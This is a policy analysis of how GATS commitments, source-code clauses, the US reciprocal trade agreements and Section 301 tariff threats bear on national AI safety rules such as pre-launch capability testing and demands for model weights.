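The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) has bound the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) since 1995. It covers services that a company supplies over the internet from abroad or through a local office. A member's duties depend largely on its own list of commitments, which sets out the services it has opened to foreign suppliers and any limits it has kept.

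WTO members' lists of the services they agreed to open to foreign suppliers mostly date from the 1990s and have no entry for AI. Many include computer services such as data processing, which the EU and the United States opened widely. A general chatbot probably belongs under that heading. A host could argue that a model that makes films or gives medical advice falls under a different heading, where the host promised less. But WTO judges have read old headings broadly. In a 2009 case about China, they held that a commitment on distributing sound recordings covered music sold online.

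If the host has made a commitment, the market-access rule forbids it from imposing six kinds of limit unless it has reserved them in its list. Most are numerical, such as a cap on the number of suppliers, the value of their sales or the share that foreigners may own, and none is a safety requirement.

The national-treatment rule also applies only where the host has made a commitment. It requires the host to treat foreign services and suppliers no less favourably than similar domestic ones. Compliance depends on whether a measure puts foreigners at a competitive disadvantage in practice, regardless of whether its wording is the same for both groups. The EU can therefore defend requiring only foreign providers to appoint an authorised representative, since providers based in the EU are already within reach of its authorities.

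Several newer agreements are stricter about local presence. The CPTPP (among Pacific countries and Britain), the USMCA (between the United States, Mexico and Canada) and the US–South Korea trade agreement generally bar a country from requiring a foreign supplier to open a representative office before selling services across the border. South Korea's representative rule may still be allowed, because an outside law firm acting as agent is arguably not an office. Vietnam, a CPTPP member, can defend its rule more easily because it accepts an authorised representative instead of a commercial presence.

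The most-favoured-nation rule in the GATS forbids a host to treat one country's providers worse than another's when they offer similar services. It applies even where the host has made no commitment, apart from exemptions that members listed in advance. A general ban on Chinese chatbots would break this rule unless an exception applied. The American bans on DeepSeek mostly fall outside it because they concern the government's own systems, and the GATS largely excludes government purchasing.

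A host that breaks one of these rules can still win a dispute by proving that an exception applies. The GATS allows measures necessary to protect public morals, public order, or human life and health, or to enforce otherwise lawful rules on matters such as privacy and safety. The public-order exception requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. A separate exception for essential security interests covers mainly military supply, nuclear materials, war and international emergencies.

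To decide whether a measure is necessary, judges weigh the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim and how much it restricts trade. They then compare it with less restrictive alternatives that the complaining country proposes. The host can reject an alternative that it could not realistically carry out or that would give people less protection than it has chosen to provide. Even a necessary measure fails if the host applies it in an arbitrary or unjustifiably discriminatory way, or uses it as disguised protection for local firms.

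A rule meant to stop AI-assisted attacks on hospitals would easily satisfy the first part of this test. Showing that the rule helps would be harder, because the science of testing models is young and nobody has measured how many attacks such tests prevent. But judges do not always require figures. In a 2007 dispute over Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres, they accepted well-supported reasoning about benefits that would take years to appear.

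### How the United States lost over online gambling

The leading case on remote services began in 2003, when Antigua and Barbuda complained to the WTO about American laws that stopped its online casinos from taking bets from Americans. The United States argued that it had never agreed to open gambling to foreigners, but in April 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body held that gambling was covered by the phrase "other recreational services (except sporting)" in its list of market-opening commitments.

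The United States also argued that a ban was not a numerical limit, but the judges treated a complete ban on remote supply as a limit of zero, which broke the market-access rule.

The United States defended its ban on remote gambling by arguing that such gambling encouraged money laundering, fraud and gambling by children. A lower panel rejected this defence because the United States had not first negotiated with Antigua. The Appellate Body reversed that finding because talks with an uncertain outcome are not an alternative to a law, and it accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals and order. The United States still lost, because a federal law on horse racing appeared to let American companies take remote bets and it could not show that the ban applied equally to American and foreign companies.

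A host that blocked all foreign chatbots while leaving local ones online would probably lose in the same way, however serious its safety concerns. A ban on every chatbot with a particular dangerous ability would be much easier to defend.

Antigua gained little from its victory. The United States did not open its market and began withdrawing the commitment. In 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate, for instance by suspending protection for American copyrights, but only by up to $21 million a year. Antigua had asked for more than $3.4 billion. Enforcement has since weakened. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing it. The EU, China and others have agreed to use arbitration instead, but the United States has not.

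### Product standards and services

The WTO's detailed rules on technical standards, in its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, cover only goods. They forbid product requirements that restrict trade more than necessary, and they generally require governments to use suitable international standards. Governments must also give foreign manufacturers access to testing and certification on terms no worse than those for local manufacturers. The rules cover a hospital robot with an AI model inside it, but almost certainly not a model that a hospital uses through a web browser.

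The GATS has a weaker equivalent, which requires a host to administer its rules on committed services reasonably, objectively and impartially. More than 60 WTO members have also agreed to base their licensing decisions on objective and transparent criteria. India's short-lived 2024 advisory, which never explained how to apply for permission, would have been hard to defend under that standard.

### Source-code clauses

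Some trade agreements also have source-code clauses, which restrict what a government can ask to see. These clauses respond to a real abuse, in which a country makes a foreign firm hand over valuable technology before it may sell there. Irion (2022) notes in *Algorithms Off-limits?* that the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States include the clause even in agreements with one another, though none of them is accused of this practice. They wanted to build support for the clause before negotiating with other countries.

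The texts that Irion reproduces differ in ways that matter for AI.

| | CPTPP | USMCA | EU–UK agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Mass-market software, except for critical infrastructure | Any software owned by a person or company from another member | Any software owned by a person or company from the other side |
| Demands covered | Those made as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | As in the CPTPP | Any requirement to transfer or give access |
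| Algorithms | Not mentioned | Covered if expressed in source code | Not mentioned |
| Access for investigations | No specific exception | Regulators and courts, for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case | Courts, competition authorities and regulators protecting the public safety of users online |
| Other exceptions | Commercial contracts, patents, and orders to modify code | None in the clause | Voluntary transfers, intellectual property and some public purchasing; general exceptions can cover certification |

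Under the CPTPP clause, a regulator may order a company to change its code but has no specific right to look at the code first. All three agreements also have general exceptions outside the clause, similar to those in the GATS.

The clauses protect only companies from countries that are parties to the agreement. OpenAI can't rely on the CPTPP, which the United States left before it took effect, unless a subsidiary in a member country owns the software. None of the three agreements protects DeepSeek. The EU and the United States have no such clause between them to stop the European Commission from demanding source code from American providers, as its July 2026 regulation allows.

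Irion argues that these clauses obstruct audits. The exceptions mostly let an authority investigate a particular company once it has a reason to. They do not clearly allow a law requiring every developer to open its code to inspection before launch. They also cover regulators and courts but leave out academics, journalists and independent experts, even though academics found the code Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests. A government that relies on the general exceptions has to prove its case, which is risky while countries still disagree about how to audit an algorithm.

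The usual reply is that the exceptions are wide enough. A pre-launch check of one model could count as an "examination" under the USMCA, but the word "specific" makes routine checks of every model harder to defend. Under the EU–UK text, the general exceptions can apply to certification. The EU's draft agreement with Mexico went further and gave certification as an example of how a government might ensure security and safety. Irion accepts that limiting checks to high-risk systems, as the draft AI Act did, would make them easier to justify.

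Irion also argues that the clauses protect application programming interfaces, through which other software sends requests to a model and receives its answers, because programmers write these in source code too. This argument is less convincing, because a tester can send a model 10,000 questions and read its answers without seeing the interface's code. It is stronger against a law that requires companies to build or disclose a particular interface.

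Most tests for dangerous capabilities work by asking the model questions, so trade clauses that protect source code are less likely to block these tests than to block code audits. Governments also disagree about the clauses. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for one in WTO talks on digital trade, partly to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies, and the text that negotiators settled on in 2024 has none.

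### Whether model weights are source code

A regulator may care more about a model's weights than its code, because whoever has the weights can run the model without safeguards or retrain it. None of the three clauses mentions weights, and no trade tribunal appears to have ruled on them.

The wording of the trade agreements suggests that model weights are not source code. Irion starts from the dictionary definition of source code, "a program in a source language". Weights are numbers, and a separate program has to load them before they do anything. Irion argues that code written by a machine still counts as source code, but weights are not code in any programming language. The USMCA comes closer to covering weights because it also covers algorithms, which it defines as a sequence of steps for solving a problem, but it protects an algorithm only when it is expressed in source code.

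The argument that protections for source code also cover model weights has some merit. Judges interpret a treaty in light of its purpose, which here is to stop governments from taking what makes a foreign firm's software valuable. In a large language model, that is mostly the weights. Developers also change a model's behaviour by adjusting its weights, much as programmers change a program by editing its source code. But negotiators who wanted to protect everything valuable could have written a broader clause, and the United States has recently done so.

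### The Agreements on Reciprocal Trade

During Donald Trump's second term, the United States has negotiated a series of Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, which contain promises about both tariffs and regulation. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026) reproduces their digital terms. CCIA is a trade association that wants these terms enforced and copied elsewhere, so its commentary is not impartial, but the treaty text it quotes is useful. On 18 August 2026, CCIA listed ten concluded agreements, with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan.

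All ten agreements prohibit discrimination against American digital services or products, though Bangladesh's covers only products. This leaves room for safety rules, so Indonesia and Malaysia could still block Grok, as they did in January 2026, provided they would do the same to a local chatbot. A footnote in Malaysia's agreement also confirms its "right to regulate in the public interest".

The clause on market entry is much broader than the older source-code clauses. The partner may not require an American company to transfer or give access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. Model weights are almost certainly proprietary knowledge, so this clause protects them even if they are not source code.

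The exceptions are narrower than the ban. All ten agreements let regulators and courts demand material for a specific investigation, inspection or court case, but the exception refers only to source code and algorithms expressed in it. On a literal reading, a regulator investigating an accident could demand the program that loads the weights but not the weights themselves. A partner could answer that the ban does not cover an order in a single investigation, because such an order is not a condition of doing business. This is probably the better reading, but adding model weights to the exception would have settled the matter. Malaysia has the widest exceptions, which also cover software for critical infrastructure and the supervision of financial firms.

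Eight of the agreements include a promise to allow "the free transfer of data across trusted borders" for business. The passages CCIA quotes do not define a trusted border. The promise could help a provider examine its logs from several countries together, which data localisation rules can prevent.

Indonesia has also agreed not to require companies to process data, particularly financial data, in the country, as long as its authorities get "immediate, direct, complete, and ongoing access" to data held abroad. India's central bank wanted similar access to payment data. Bangladesh promised to drop a rule that made companies give the authorities their encryption keys. Dropping the rule should make users safer, whatever the commercial motive.

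No tribunal enforces these agreements. A government that thinks its partner has broken one should hold consultations "when practicable", and may then act under its own law. Most of the agreements also say they do not stop either side from imposing further tariffs for reasons such as unfair trade practices or national security. Bangladesh's agreement lets the United States restore the tariff that Trump announced for the country in April 2025. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs based on emergency powers, according to JD Supra's *Administration Announces New Section 301 Investigations Into Structural Excess Capacity* (2026). The United States would therefore probably need another legal basis to restore that tariff.

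It is unclear which of the ten agreements are in force. Each takes effect only after both sides complete their domestic procedures and notify each other. The wait then ranges from none for Cambodia to 90 days for Indonesia. CCIA lists these conditions but doesn't give a date on which any agreement took effect, and it describes what the digital terms could achieve "if operationalized". A host that has signed but not ratified an agreement faces political pressure to comply but does not yet have the full legal duty to do so.

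The United States has also reached looser understandings with the EU, India, South Korea and Britain. The one with South Korea states that American companies will not face discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in the country's digital laws. CCIA treats this as a political commitment that is not legally enforceable.

### One safety test under four designs

Suppose a country has opened computer services under the GATS without reserving any limits, and has one of the new agreements with the United States in force. It passes a law requiring every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to pass a dangerous-capability test before launch. Any qualified laboratory, domestic or foreign, may run the test by sending questions to the model. The table shows how this law and three variations would probably fare.

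| Design | GATS | Older source-code clauses | Agreement with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every large model, any qualified laboratory | Probably lawful | Not relevant, because testers see only answers | Probably lawful |
| Foreign firms' models only | Breaks national treatment, and an exception is unlikely to help | Not relevant | Breaks the non-discrimination duty |
| Every large model, local laboratories only | Doubtful | Not relevant | Doubtful |
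| Every large model, with weights handed over | Probably lawful if the host treats everyone alike | Probably not covered | Breaks the market-entry clause |

In its basic form, the law sets no cap on the number of providers and applies equally to all of them. An American provider might object that the threshold catches only foreign firms, because the host has no developer that large. The host could answer that training compute is a rough guide to danger and that a local firm would face the same test once it grew. This answer would be weaker if the host had set the threshold just above its own largest model.

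The agreement with the United States leaves one ground for challenging a pre-launch testing requirement, because testing a model could count as giving "access to a particular technology". The clause mainly concerns handing over know-how, and a tester who receives the model's answers learns little about how it works. A cautious host could still avoid the dispute by letting the provider run the test under observation and submit the results.

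A testing requirement that applied only to foreign firms' models would be the easiest version to challenge. The host could say the test was necessary to protect life, but it would then have to explain why local models with the same abilities were exempt. The United States lost the gambling case on almost exactly this point. Most host countries have no developer near the threshold, so they can include domestic firms without burdening any of them.

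Requiring a local laboratory favours firms that already work nearby and shuts out foreign laboratories, even though the rule looks neutral. If the host has also opened technical testing to foreigners, the governments of those laboratories could bring a separate complaint. The complaining country would propose the obvious alternative of letting foreign laboratories qualify under the host's own standards or accepting their results through mutual recognition. The host's best defence is secrecy, because a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may rely on classified information that the host could reasonably refuse to send abroad. That defence would not justify the same restriction on tests that don't need such information, such as a test for rude answers.

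Demanding the model's weights conflicts most clearly with the American agreement and raises the same export-licence and theft problems as keeping a reserve copy. The host could instead inspect the model on the provider's premises, or have testers use a version with its safeguards turned off. Either would give it most of the information it needs. Testing from outside is also consistent with the older source-code clauses, which makes it both the most legally secure design and the safest.

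### Section 301 and the pressure on Europe

A host can pass all these tests and still face American tariffs. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate foreign practices and respond with trade restrictions. Under the law, a practice can be "unreasonable" even if it breaks no international agreement, so the United States can act even if it has no case at the WTO.

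Most of the recent American complaints concern the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act. In July 2026, 25 members of Congress urged Trump to act against these laws (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). They said the laws fell mainly on companies such as Apple, Google and Meta, but the European Commission denies this (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

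On 23 July the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Greer responded the same day in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), calling two other EU measures, on Android and Google's search service, "a de facto forced technology transfer". Source-code clauses in trade agreements respond to the same complaint, so the United States might one day describe a demand for model weights the same way.

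Trump announced the next day that the United States would "immediately initiate a 301 Investigation", according to Reuters' *Trump says US to launch EU probe over 'illegal' Google fine*. It is unclear whether a formal case followed. Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* noted that a new investigation would take months, though Trump could revive a dormant one into European digital taxes. Three months later, on 29 October, the Washington think tank ITIF was still recommending an investigation of the Digital Markets Act if negotiations failed, which suggests that no such investigation was under way.

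A separate investigation has moved faster. In March 2026, USTR opened cases into excess manufacturing capacity in 16 economies, including the EU and five of the ten countries with reciprocal trade agreements, so signing an agreement had not protected those five from investigation (USTR, 2026). In November it found against 14 economies, and it has proposed a 15 per cent tariff on EU goods, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026). The findings concern manufacturing rather than the EU's technology rules, although the tariffs could become a bargaining chip in talks about both.

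The evidence that foreign regulators treat American companies unfairly comes largely from groups that want the United States to retaliate. ITIF, whose funders include technology companies, argues for retaliation in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). In *Comments of ITIF*, a filing to USTR, Balbontin and Nagrath (2026) count $21.7 billion in foreign fines on American technology companies between 2018 and July 2026. They also report that South Korea's competition authority fined American firms 21 times as much as Korean ones on average between 2016 and 2025.

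These figures do not prove discrimination, because regulators often base fines on turnover and the American companies involved are among the largest in the world. A fair comparison would match firms by size and offence. The South Korean gap is large enough to justify that comparison, and the filing makes part of it by showing that a disparity remains when cases about abuse of market power are excluded. But the fines concern competition, so they provide little evidence about whether AI safety rules are fair.

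### Rules that changed under pressure

Some rules have changed after American pressure. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. In May 2026 its broadcasting regulator raised the contribution that large foreign streaming services must make to local content from 5 to 15 per cent of their Canadian revenue. The government ordered a review the following month and later offered public money to replace the original 5 per cent. Balbontin and Nagrath attribute the backlash largely to American interests. Malaysia promised in its reciprocal trade agreement to stop requiring American social media and cloud companies to pay 6 per cent of their local revenue into a national fund.

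The EU has mostly held firm on fines. In early September 2025 it reportedly delayed one against Google while it waited for the United States to cut tariffs on cars, and The Hill cites a Reuters report that the EU's trade commissioner had raised questions about the decision. Days later the Commission fined Google almost €3 billion, and Trump threatened an investigation, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Threatens Trade Actions After EU Fines Google Over Ads* (2025).

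USTR has also threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that USTR named the French AI developer Mistral among them. Restricting Mistral in the United States would punish one of the few European firms that the EU can supervise directly, for a dispute in which Mistral has no part.

The Omnibus's delay to the EU's high-risk AI rules is the main case where US threats under Section 301 may have affected AI regulation, though some European companies also wanted the delay. No country appears to have dropped a test for dangerous capabilities or a security duty because of such a threat, but few countries have these requirements.

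The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic around 5 January 2027, when comments on the proposed 15 per cent tariff close. If the Commission postpones the investigations, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it needed more evidence or was worried about Europe's exports.
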